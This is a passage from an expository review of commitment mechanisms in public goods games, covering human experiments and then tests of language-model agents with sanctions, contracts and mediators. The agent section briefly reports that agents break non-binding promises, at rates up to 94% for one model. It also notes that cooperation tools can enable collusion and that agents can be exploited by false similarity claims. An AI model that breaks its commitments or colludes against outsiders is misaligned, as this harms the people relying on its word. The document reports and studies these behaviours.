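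A deposit makes breaking an agreement costly without anyone having to collect a fine later. Cherry and McEvoy (2013), in *Enforcing Compliance with Environmental Agreements in the Absence of Strong Institutions*, asked people to decide whether to join an agreement and pay a deposit before they contributed. If enough people joined, members who contributed as agreed got their deposits back. If too few joined, everyone who had paid a deposit got it back and the group played the ordinary game.

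Groups earned nearly the maximum possible when the agreement required everyone to join. When it required only some members to join, deposits were far less effective and in some cases disruptive.

*When Does Informal Enforcement Work?* reports a similar pattern in an experiment modelled on environmental treaties. Participants could free-ride by staying out of an agreement or by joining and not complying. Enforcing compliance made members significantly more likely to comply only when the rules also enforced participation. This supports the previous section's argument that money for compliance does little unless people have a reason to join.

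In *Refundable Deposits as Enforcement Mechanisms in Cooperative Agreements* (Cherry and McEvoy, 2017), deposits too small to deter free-riding still raised contributions, even when people were uncertain how much the public good would benefit them. Cherry and McEvoy think paying a deposit helps members coordinate. That would make sense for conditional cooperators, who mainly need to know that others intend to contribute.

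### Agreeing to be punished together

Deposits and fines both require a record of who contributed. Duell and colleagues studied groups of four that could see the exact total contribution but received reports on individual members that were wrong 40% of the time. Each group stayed together for 50 rounds. In each round, players contributed either all 20 of their tokens or none, and each contribution returned 10 tokens to every member.

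Before each round in one version, members voted on a collective punishment, under which everyone would lose 20 tokens if anyone failed to contribute. The computer picked one member's vote at random and applied it. If the scheme is in force and the other three contribute, a member who withholds gains 10 tokens but loses 20 to the punishment. If somebody else withholds, a member loses another 10 tokens by contributing. The scheme therefore turns the dilemma into a coordination problem, in which each member does better by contributing if everyone else does.

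In the last ten rounds, over 60% of players contributed in groups that could commit in advance to collective punishment, compared with 34% in groups with no punishment and 29% in groups with ordinary peer punishment. Collective punishment did no better than peer punishment when members decided on it only after seeing the contributions. When members committed in advance to punishing individuals, about 50% contributed. Deciding on the punishment beforehand therefore seems to matter more than punishing everyone together.

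Groups that adopt the scheme might be more cooperative to begin with. Letting a randomly chosen vote decide helps separate this from the scheme's effect, because among groups with the same number of votes in favour, chance determined which ones got the scheme. In the next table, each member would earn 30 tokens if nobody contributed and 50 if everybody did.

| Votes in favour | Contributing with the scheme | Contributing without it | Earnings with the scheme | Earnings without it |
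|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 33% | – | 36.6 |
| 1 | 55% | 44% | 33.8 | 37.8 |
| 2 | 76% | 43% | 35.1 | 34.6 |
| 3 | 92% | 56% | 44.4 | 40.6 |
| 4 | 98% | – | 48.1 | – |

The scheme raised contributions significantly when it had two or three votes in favour. None of the differences in earnings was significant at the 5% level, but the pattern is plausible, because when only one member wants the scheme, the others often fail to contribute and everyone earns less.

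The benefits also took time to appear. Over all 50 rounds, players who could adopt the scheme earned an average of 38.8 tokens, slightly less than the 40 earned without any punishment. In the last ten rounds they earned about 40, compared with 36.8 without punishment. Collective punishment is worth considering only for groups that will stay together for a long time and already support it. Groups with reliable individual records have less need for it, since Duell and colleagues found that ordinary peer punishment worked when reports were accurate.

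### Organizations that bind their members

Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2009), in *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*, let groups create an organization whose members had to contribute everything. Groups of four played 20 rounds with 20 points each. In every round, players first said whether they were willing to join. Those who were willing then learned how many others were, and any one of them could veto the organization. If it went ahead, the computer contributed all the members' points, and the members split a cost of 2 points. Everyone else could contribute any amount they liked.

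The marginal per capita return was 0.4 in some groups and 0.65 in others. The table gives earnings if outsiders contribute nothing, and how often the organization went ahead when a given number of players were willing to join.

| Return | Willing to join | Each member earns | Each outsider earns | Went ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2 | 15.0 | 36 | 3% |
| 0.4 | 3 | 23.3 | 44 | 23% |
| 0.4 | 4 | 31.5 | – | 69% |
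| 0.65 | 2 | 25.0 | 46 | 38% |
| 0.65 | 3 | 38.3 | 59 | 37% |
| 0.65 | 4 | 51.5 | – | 91% |

A player who cares only about money should accept any organization that pays more than the 20 points they would earn if nobody contributed. Three members are enough for that at a return of 0.4, yet players usually vetoed three-member organizations. Over all 20 rounds, the organization went ahead 43% of the time at the lower return and 61% at the higher one. When it went ahead, it included all four players 83% of the time at the lower return and 68% at the higher one.

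Kosfeld and colleagues explain the vetoes by a dislike of unequal earnings. At a return of 0.4, three members gain 3.3 points each from the organization but end up 20.7 points behind the outsider. At 0.65, the gap is the same but they gain 18.3 points each, so they give up much more by vetoing. As this explanation predicts, three-member organizations were more common at the higher return. But groups kept the same members from round to round, so players may also have vetoed to push the fourth person into joining in the next round.

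At the lower return, the option to form an organization more than doubled contributions, from 5.0 to 10.6 points. Groups with the option achieved 51% of the possible gain in earnings, after the organization's cost, compared with 25% for groups without it. At the higher return, contributions rose only from 12.4 to 14.1 points and the share of the possible gain from 62% to 70%, and neither increase was statistically significant. When players at the higher return had the option but no organization formed, they contributed 8.5 points, compared with 12.4 for players who never had the option. That difference was only marginally significant, but it suggests that a failed attempt at agreement can reduce contributions.

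### Asking less of members

If people stay out because membership demands too much, a designer might try demanding less. Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm (2010), in *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, tested this with 500 students in groups of ten. In each of ten rounds, players contributed between 0 and 100 units and earned

10 × (the group's total contribution) − (own contribution)²

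Each further unit costs more than the last, so a selfish player contributes 5 units rather than nothing. Each player earns 475 if everyone does this, and 2,500 if everyone contributes 50, the best amount for the group.

Under one rule, coalition members had to contribute the amount that maximized their combined earnings, which for each member was 5 units times the number of members. In a coalition of three, each member would therefore contribute 15 units. With the seven outsiders giving 5 each, each member would earn 575, and a member who left would earn the same. In a coalition of four, each member would earn 700, but one who left would earn 775. Theory therefore predicts that only three people will join. If the rule requires half as much, the same reasoning predicts a coalition of six.

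Dannenberg and colleagues tested a different rule, under which each member proposed a minimum contribution and the lowest proposal applied to all members. They tried it both with voluntary membership and with all ten players included automatically.

| Rule | Average number of members | Average contribution | Average earnings | Contribution in the last five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | – | 12.3 | 905 | 8.9 |
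| Full requirement, voluntary | 3.5 | 12.1 | 959 | 10.9 |
| Half requirement, voluntary | 3.2 | 8.5 | 727 | 7.9 |
| Lowest proposal, voluntary | 5.1 | 14.8 | 1,060 | 13.4 |
| Lowest proposal, everyone included | 10 | 22.1 | 1,419 | 27.5 |

Halving the requirement attracted no additional members, so contributions fell. Letting members choose the requirement attracted more people, perhaps because members could see how many others had joined before deciding how much to promise. However, larger coalitions chose requirements further below the level that was best for them, and people were less likely to join after a round with a strict requirement.

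The lowest-proposal rule worked best when nobody could stay out. Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm (2014), in *Participation and Commitment in Voluntary Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, likewise conclude that coalitions are less effective when people are free to stay out. Like the group-wide pledges in Chen and Komorita's experiment, the rule ensures that members' own promises don't commit them to giving more than the others. But one cautious member can still keep the minimum low, and only some groups reached the best level.

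Changing how members vote on their commitment doesn't seem to solve the problem. *Coalition Formation and Voting In Public Goods Games* (2012) compared unanimity, a qualified majority and a simple majority, and found no significant difference in welfare.

### Requiring everyone to join

A strict threshold has an advantage once an agreement forms, because everyone contributes and there are no outsiders to resent. But a single refusal prevents the agreement. Kosfeld and colleagues' data give an idea of how much this might matter. At a return of 0.4, all four players were willing to join in 114 of the 220 rounds played, and exactly three were willing in another 65.

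If the organization had taken effect automatically whenever enough players were willing, a threshold of four would have produced an agreement in 52% of rounds, and a threshold of three in 81%. An organization of four earns the group 46 points after costs, and one of three earns it 34. The average gain per round, excluding all other contributions, would have been about 24 points with a threshold of four and 34 with a threshold of three.

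This calculation assumes that the threshold doesn't affect people's willingness to join. But in the centralized model, players no longer gained by refusing once a single refusal could block the agreement, so a strict threshold may also make people more willing to join.

McEvoy, Murphy and colleagues (2008) observed both effects in *The Problem of Maintaining Compliance within Stable Coalitions*. Their coalitions could form only with a minimum number of members, who also had to pay an outside inspector to check that they contributed. Because of the inspection cost, a coalition needed more members to be worthwhile. Raising the minimum for this reason, while still letting some people stay out, made coalitions rarer and reduced contributions. But when a coalition could form only if everyone joined, coalitions formed more often and contributions rose significantly.

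A higher threshold can thus make agreement harder without removing the temptation to stay out. Only requiring everyone to join removes it completely. The experiments support this requirement for small groups whose members understand the consequences of refusing. They provide less evidence about large groups, where an accidental refusal is more likely to block the agreement.

### How the models' predictions hold up

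Low thresholds work badly in both the models and the experiments. For Kosfeld and colleagues' game with a return of 0.4 (a multiplier of 1.6), the formulas for both personalized and centralized commitments require all four members to commit. Most of the organizations that people formed included all four.

With a return of 0.65, the multiplier is 2.6 and both formulas allow one refusal, but people vetoed 63% of the organizations with three willing members. In the models, outsiders' higher earnings lead other agents to copy them, whereas people seem to turn down a profitable agreement because the outsider would gain more than they would. If a designer allows one refusal because the formula permits it, the remaining members may not go ahead.

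The minimum penalty in the models doesn't reliably predict how many people will comply. Cherry and McEvoy's small deposits helped even though they were too low, in theory, to deter free-riding. In McEvoy and colleagues' experiment, many members broke their commitments even though the expected fine was large enough to make complying worthwhile. It makes sense to set the penalty well above the minimum where possible, but a group that can't afford a large deposit may still benefit from a small one.

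Kosfeld and colleagues made members' contributions automatic in their main experiment, so members could not break the agreement. In an extra version, members could break it and pay a fine. People learned more slowly in that version, but the results did not otherwise differ significantly.

### Who arranges the agreement, and who pays

The models' most important prediction concerns the cost of arranging an agreement, and the experiments hardly test it. Han and colleagues pointed out in 2016 that Chen and Komorita's pledges and Cherry and McEvoy's deposits cost nothing to arrange. Cherry and McEvoy also set up the deposit scheme themselves, so no player had to propose it. Kosfeld and colleagues charged members for their organization, but always 2 points. The limit for a centralized agreement in their lower-return game is 48 points, so we learn little from a charge of 2 about how much people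 would tolerate.

None of these experiments compares personalized with centralized commitments at the same cost. A direct test could use the four-member game with 20 tokens each, a multiplier of 1.6, a requirement that everyone commit and an arrangement cost of 8 tokens. This cost is above the limit of 5.8 for personalized commitments and well below the limit for centralized ones. If people behave like the agents in the models, they should stop proposing agreements themselves but accept one from a central party.

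People who think ahead might behave differently. Someone who expects no one else to propose an agreement can pay all 8 tokens and still earn 24, which is more than the 20 they would earn if nobody contributed. Each of the others would earn 32, so everyone would prefer somebody else to pay. With a central party, each member would pay 2 tokens and earn 30.

The experiment should include a third set of groups, in which members propose the agreement and everyone who accepts it shares the cost. The group models do not include this arrangement either. If these groups do as well as those with a central party, there is no need to pay for one.

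## Giving AI agents sanctions, contracts or mediators

Language-model agents can in principle join any of the schemes described so far, because software can show them the rules, count their votes and move their money. However, they may not respond as people do, and they differ so much from one another that a result for one model may not hold for another. The evidence in this section comes from tests in which AI agents played for points.

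### Rewards and punishments

When Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach let people choose between a group with sanctions and one without, nearly everyone eventually chose the group with sanctions. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang et al., 2025) adapted the experiment for AI agents. Seven agents running on the same model played 15 rounds. In each round, every agent chose a group and put up to 20 tokens into that group's pool, which the researchers multiplied by 1.6. Agents in the group with sanctions could then spend up to 20 more tokens on rewarding or punishing one another. Each token spent gave the recipient one token as a reward or took away three as punishment. An agent earned 52 tokens per round if everyone contributed fully and nobody punished, and 40 if nobody contributed.

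| Model | Average contribution | Chose the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward | Average earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 100% | 0.06 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0.50 | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0.05 | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0.00 | 48.1 |
| o3-mini (high effort) | 12.6 | 70% | 0.88 | 37.0 |
| o3-mini (medium effort) | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 | 41.5 |
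| o3-mini (low effort) | 9.3 | 43% | 0.22 | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 0.08 | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 | 39.8 |

OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini are reasoning models, trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Both contributed less than the four conventional models. Every model gave more rewards than punishments, whereas people in the original experiment punished 1.66 times for every reward.

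Rewards can deter free-riding in this game, but they take more tokens than punishment does. If all seven agents are in one group, an agent gains 15.4 tokens by withholding its 20. The other six can cancel that gain by spending one token each on punishment. With rewards, each would have to send about 2.6 tokens to every contributor and nothing to free-riders. The group loses nothing overall, because rewards only move tokens between members. But an agent that contributes and sends no rewards keeps about 15 tokens that the others give away, so rewards have second-order free-riders too.

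Punishment explains why contributions and earnings rank the models differently. GPT-4o never punished and earned the most, although it contributed 5 tokens less than Llama-3.3-70B. Given what they contributed, o3-mini's agents at high effort would have earned an average of 47.5 tokens without punishment. They earned 37.0, less than if nobody had contributed. The 37.0 figure comes from a single run, as does the one for o1-preview.

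These results come from models that the researchers ran between January and March 2025. They don't show that sanctions raised contributions, because the agents chose their own groups. A model that contributes regardless of the stakes would do well in either group.

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) compared games with and without a punishment stage. The agents ran on six sizes of Qwen 2.5, a freely available family of fairly small models, and played Herrmann and colleagues' ten-round game in groups of four. In the last round, agents that could punish contributed between 0.25 and 2.3 tokens less than agents that could not. In the human experiments Teo uses for comparison, punishment raised last-round contributions by about 12 tokens.

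Punishment did not raise the agents' contributions at any model size, although they had less room to improve than people did. Without punishment, the agents contributed between 8 and 15.6 tokens in the last round, compared with about 3 for people. Three of the six model sizes punished high contributors more than low ones, and two of these did so in the first round, before anyone had a punishment to avenge. The largest model mostly punished low contributors, but this did not raise its groups' contributions. Teo treats these patterns as provisional because they changed with the wording of the prompt. The software also counted unreadable answers as zero punishment, so the agents may have punished more than was recorded.

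### How agents propose contracts and mediators

Contracts and mediators fix the consequences before play, whereas peer sanctions work only if agents punish the right members afterwards. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested contracts and mediators on the same agents, along with two schemes that rely on agents' past behaviour.

Their public goods game has three players with one unit each and a multiplier of 1.5, so every unit contributed returns 0.5 to each player. All three earn 1 unit if nobody contributes and 1.5 if everybody does, while a lone free-rider earns 2. The researchers told each agent to maximize its own points. They ran every combination of six models three times. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B.

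A mediator is a program that moves on behalf of any agent that delegates to it. The agents design it themselves:

1. Each agent proposes a plan, which states what the mediator will do for its delegators if one, two or all three agents delegate.
2. The agents vote, approving as many plans as they like. The plan with the most approvals wins, and the software picks at random if there is a tie.
3. Each agent reads the winning plan and either delegates or makes its own move.

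A contract adds payments between the players:

1. Each agent proposes one payment for contributing and one for withholding. A player either receives the payment from the other two in equal shares or pays it to them.
2. The agents vote as before.
3. Each agent decides whether to sign the winning contract, which takes effect only if all three sign.
4. The agents make their moves, and the software adds the payments to their earnings.

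In this example, the mediator contributes for everyone if all three agents delegate and otherwise contributes nothing. The contract makes anyone who withholds pay 1 unit to the others. The table shows what the third agent earns when the other two contribute, delegate or sign.

| Third player | No mechanism | Mediator | Contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Withholds | 2 | 1 | 1 |

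Delegating to this mediator is safe because it contributes nothing if any agent refuses to delegate. A mediator that contributed with only two delegators would fail, since the third agent could earn 2 units by staying out. The contract's penalty for withholding must exceed 0.5 units, the amount a player gains by withholding. The formula for centralized commitments, (N − r)c/N, gives the same minimum.

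Tewolde and colleagues prove that full cooperation can be an equilibrium under contracts, under mediators, or when agents are likely enough to play again and can see enough of the past. In an equilibrium, no agent gains by changing only its own strategy. But everyone free-riding is also an equilibrium in each case, so a designer can't predict from theory alone which scheme agents will use successfully.

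### Results across four games and in the public goods game

The other three games were the prisoner's dilemma, a trust game in which one player decides whether to invest with another, and the traveler's dilemma, in which each of two sellers gains by undercutting the other's price. To combine the results, the researchers rescaled earnings so that 0 is what players earn if nobody cooperates and 1 is what they earn if everybody does. The last column of the table shows earnings on that scale for the public goods game alone.

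| Mechanism | Four games, scaled | Public goods game, units per player | Public goods game, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 1.02 | 0.03 |
| Reputation, with partners' earlier partners | 0.23 | 1.05 | 0.10 |
| Reputation, partners only | 0.32 | 1.09 | 0.17 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 1.17 | 0.33 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.24 | 0.47 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.44 | 0.88 |

Under repetition, the same agents had an 80% chance of playing another round together and could see the last three rounds. Under reputation, partners changed every round and agents saw how their new partners had behaved before.

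Without a mechanism, every model except GPT-4o free-rode almost all the time, including the two that did not use reasoning. The contrast between reasoning and conventional models from early 2025 therefore does not hold for these newer models. Results also depend on the test's set-up. GPT-4o contributed 13.7 of its 20 tokens in Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' repeated game, where the prompt gave the agents no goal, but it free-rode about 80% of the time in Tewolde and colleagues' one-off game, where the prompt told it to maximize its own points.

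More recent models behave similarly. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, tested nine models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, on a one-off prisoner's dilemma. All except GPT-4o defected essentially every time when they had no mechanism to help them cooperate.

In the public goods game, contracts achieved nearly twice as much of the possible gain as mediation, although mediation did almost as well on average across the four games. This is partly because the proposed contracts were better designed. Of these, 94% made contributing the best choice whatever the others did. Only about two thirds of the proposed mediators made delegating the best response when the others delegated, and those from GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 were the most likely to fail.

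For mediation to work, agents also had to delegate to the mediator they had chosen, but GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B did not do so consistently. GPT-4o sometimes recognized that delegating was its best option, then picked a move at random to stay unpredictable. If the mediator needs all three agents to delegate, one agent that doesn't is enough to stop everyone's contributions. Contracts also need every agent's signature, but agents signed the winning contract at high rates, and the best move was then easy to work out.

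Contracts were less successful at sharing the gains. Qwen3-30B averaged 1.78 units in the public goods game and Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 0.85, which is less than it would have earned if nobody had contributed. Claude's result varied a lot between repetitions, but the payments in a contract can be much larger than the amounts at stake in the game, so an agent can lose more from one bad contract than from free-riding. A designer could cap each payment slightly above what a player gains by withholding its contribution.

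### What changes when users drop the weaker models

Tewolde and colleagues also simulated users who switch to whichever model earns more. They started with equal numbers of each model and increased the share of the better earners over 1,000 steps. Without a mechanism, the more cooperative models were pushed out and average earnings fell. When the simulation included repetition, mediation or contracts, switching instead removed the models that used the mechanism badly. Agents in the final population earned about 1.50 units in the public goods game under all three mechanisms, nearly the maximum.

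A model's early success could also be misleading. In one simulation of the public goods game with contracts, Qwen3-30B was the second-highest earner at the start but the second-lowest by the end, after the mix of models around it had changed.

The simulation changes how common each model is but not how each model behaves, so it is most relevant where users choose their own agents and replace those that earn little. The earlier figures, in which contracts had a clear lead, are a better guide for a group that must accept whatever agent each member brings.

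Neither set of figures includes the cost of the mechanisms. The agents paid nothing to propose, vote, delegate or sign, and the software carried out every contract for free. In the three-player game, contracts raised average earnings by 0.42 units, so a contract system that cost each player more than that per game would leave the group worse off than with no mechanism.

### Contracts that agents negotiate themselves

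Each contract so far was a pair of numbers. Agents doing real work would more likely have to negotiate terms in conversation, and someone would later have to decide what they had agreed to.

Early research on contracts between AI agents used simpler systems trained by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by rewards. Haupt and colleagues (2024), for example, had agents bargain over a single number in a fixed contract, according to *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026). Researchers also had to build such agents for one particular scheme, which made it hard to compare schemes on the same agents.

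Wyse and colleagues let language-model agents write their own contract terms in a two-player trading game, which is not a public goods game but poses a similar problem of trust. Each player crosses a board of red and blue tiles and must pay a chip of the matching colour for every step. One player starts with red chips and the other with blue, so they often need each other's help. A player who reaches the goal gets 20 points plus 5 for each chip left. Players can promise to pay for each other's later moves, but nothing forces them to keep those promises. Without a contract, agents broke 32% of their promises on average, from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen-3-30B.

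The researchers then let the agents negotiate a binding contract before play, and tested three kinds. In one, a player could promise to give the other up to 20 points on reaching the goal. The other two set out which player would supply the chips for which tiles, one in code and the other in natural language. In the code version, a separate language model turned the conversation into a structured list of these assignments. Both players had to accept the list, and the software then transferred the chips. A player who could not supply the promised chips scored zero. In the natural-language version, the conversation itself was the contract, and the separate model reread it at every turn to decide whether it covered a move.

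On boards where neither player could finish alone, both players reached the goal in 61% of games without a contract, 79% with a code contract and 46% with a natural-language one. Both kinds of contract covered, on average, about 2.6 of the four tiles the two players needed between them, but agents with code contracts then agreed about 1.4 further deals per game to fill the gap, compared with 0.7 for agents with natural-language contracts. When agents turned down a deal, they cited the existing contract as a reason 94% of the time under natural language and 74% under code. Agents with natural-language contracts seem to have relied on them for more than they covered.

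The comparison does not isolate the effect of code, because only the code version gave both players a final list to check and accept. Letting players check and accept a written summary in ordinary language might have removed much of the difference. Each player also faced a copy of the same model, and for most models the researchers ran each board only once.

The terms of a public goods game (who contributes, how much, by when, and what they pay if they don't) are usually simple enough to write in code. Natural language may be more useful where members can't foresee everything that might happen, and Wyse and colleagues acknowledge that code may do worse there. In either case, members should see the final terms before they accept them.

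On boards where only one player could finish alone, code contracts raised the weaker player's score by 68% but did not significantly change the stronger player's. A member who does well without the group may therefore have little reason to sign, and can block any contract that requires everyone's signature.

### How these schemes relate to the two kinds of commitment

A mediator resembles a centralized commitment because in both, an outside party acts on an agreement only if enough members accept. The number needed is also the same. With three players and a multiplier of 1.5, the formula for centralized commitments requires all three to accept, and a mediator that acts even if one player refuses fails for the same reason.

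The parallel does not extend to compliance or cost. A mediator makes the contribution itself, so agents cannot commit and then fail to contribute, and no penalty is needed. This is closer to Kosfeld and colleagues' organization, where the computer contributed for the members. Delegating was also free in Tewolde and colleagues' tests, so the tests don't show whether agents would avoid paying a fee.

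A contract resembles a personalized commitment, because members propose the terms and the payments go to other members. But in Tewolde and colleagues' tests, every agent had to make a proposal, and could do so without an arrangement cost like the one that lets commitment free-riders displace proposers. The contracts could also reward contributors, whereas a personalized commitment only penalizes those who break it.

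The better results for contracts are therefore not evidence that personalized commitments work better than centralized ones. The direct test suggested for people in the previous section would also work with agents. In the three-player game, an arrangement cost of 0.4 units would be above the limit of 0.27 for personalized commitments but well below the limit of 1.5 for centralized ones.

The closest existing comparison is *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (Fu, Xu and Ren, 2026), which simulated a bank run, a borrower whose lenders can refuse to renew their loans, and a crowdfunding project that needs 14 of 15 possible pledges. In one scheme, the bank, borrower or founder asked the others to commit without payment. In another, it offered them money. In a third, the participants formed their own coalition. The table gives welfare, averaged over seven models, on a scale from 0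 (the worst possible outcome) to 1 (the best).

| Setting | No commitments | Central party, paid | Central party, unpaid | Participants' coalition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank run | 0.22 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| Loan renewal | 0.17 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Crowdfunding | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.92 |

All three kinds of commitment improved average welfare in every setting, but the differences between the last two columns are smaller than the standard errors of the averages. The schemes differed in more than who arranged them, since coalition members could see one another's positions and vote on what to tell outsiders. The bank run also differs from a public goods game, because a depositor who expects the others to stay does best to stay too.

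Payment was never the best option. Promised payments added to the central party's debts, so it made few offers and fewer participants committed. Timing seemed to matter more. 82% of simulations succeeded when over 45% of the funds were committed within three rounds, compared with 37% when the share was 10% or less. Early commitments may not have caused all of that difference, because agents that are more inclined to cooperate may also commit earlier. Still, asking for commitments at the start has little downside for a designer.

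### What a designer must supply

Designers need to consider enforcement first. In all of these tests of contracts and commitments, software carried out the agreement, and agents could not keep money they owed. Wyse and colleagues' figures for broken promises show how much enforcement can matter. A designer whose agents control their own accounts needs a deposit or the power to take payments from the agents' owners. Whoever enforces contracts should also be able to reject those that harm outsiders because, as Tewolde and colleagues warn, tools that support cooperation can also support collusion.

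The designer must also verify who the agents are and who is responsible for them. An owner who can shut down an agent and start another under a new name can escape the first agent's debts and record. Agents may not check their partners carefully themselves. Kundu and colleagues told agents how similar they were to their partner, and most models cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma when the reported similarity was high. Some, including Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, did so even when told that the score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls. A free-rider could exploit such agents by claiming to resemble them. Reported similarity was also much less effective at producing cooperation in the public goods game than in the two-player game, so even an accurate score would not replace an agreement there.

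A contract can only attach payments to actions the enforcer can observe. If some free-riders go undetected, the payment an agent owes for withholding its contribution must be larger, as with an institution's fines. The enforcer can use logs to check how much computing time an agent gave to a shared project, but the quality of the agent's work is harder to check. A mediator that controls the resource directly avoids this problem, but members have to trust it with that control.

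Finally, the designer should test the scheme with the mix of models that will use it, including the weakest. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, Wyse and colleagues, and Fu and colleagues all gave every agent in a game the same model, so their tests could not show failures that arise between different models. The prompts should also vary the agent's goal, as in the baseline tests, because GPT-4o's behaviour differed so much between the two studies. If one model keeps refusing good agreements, replacing it may help more than redesigning the contract.
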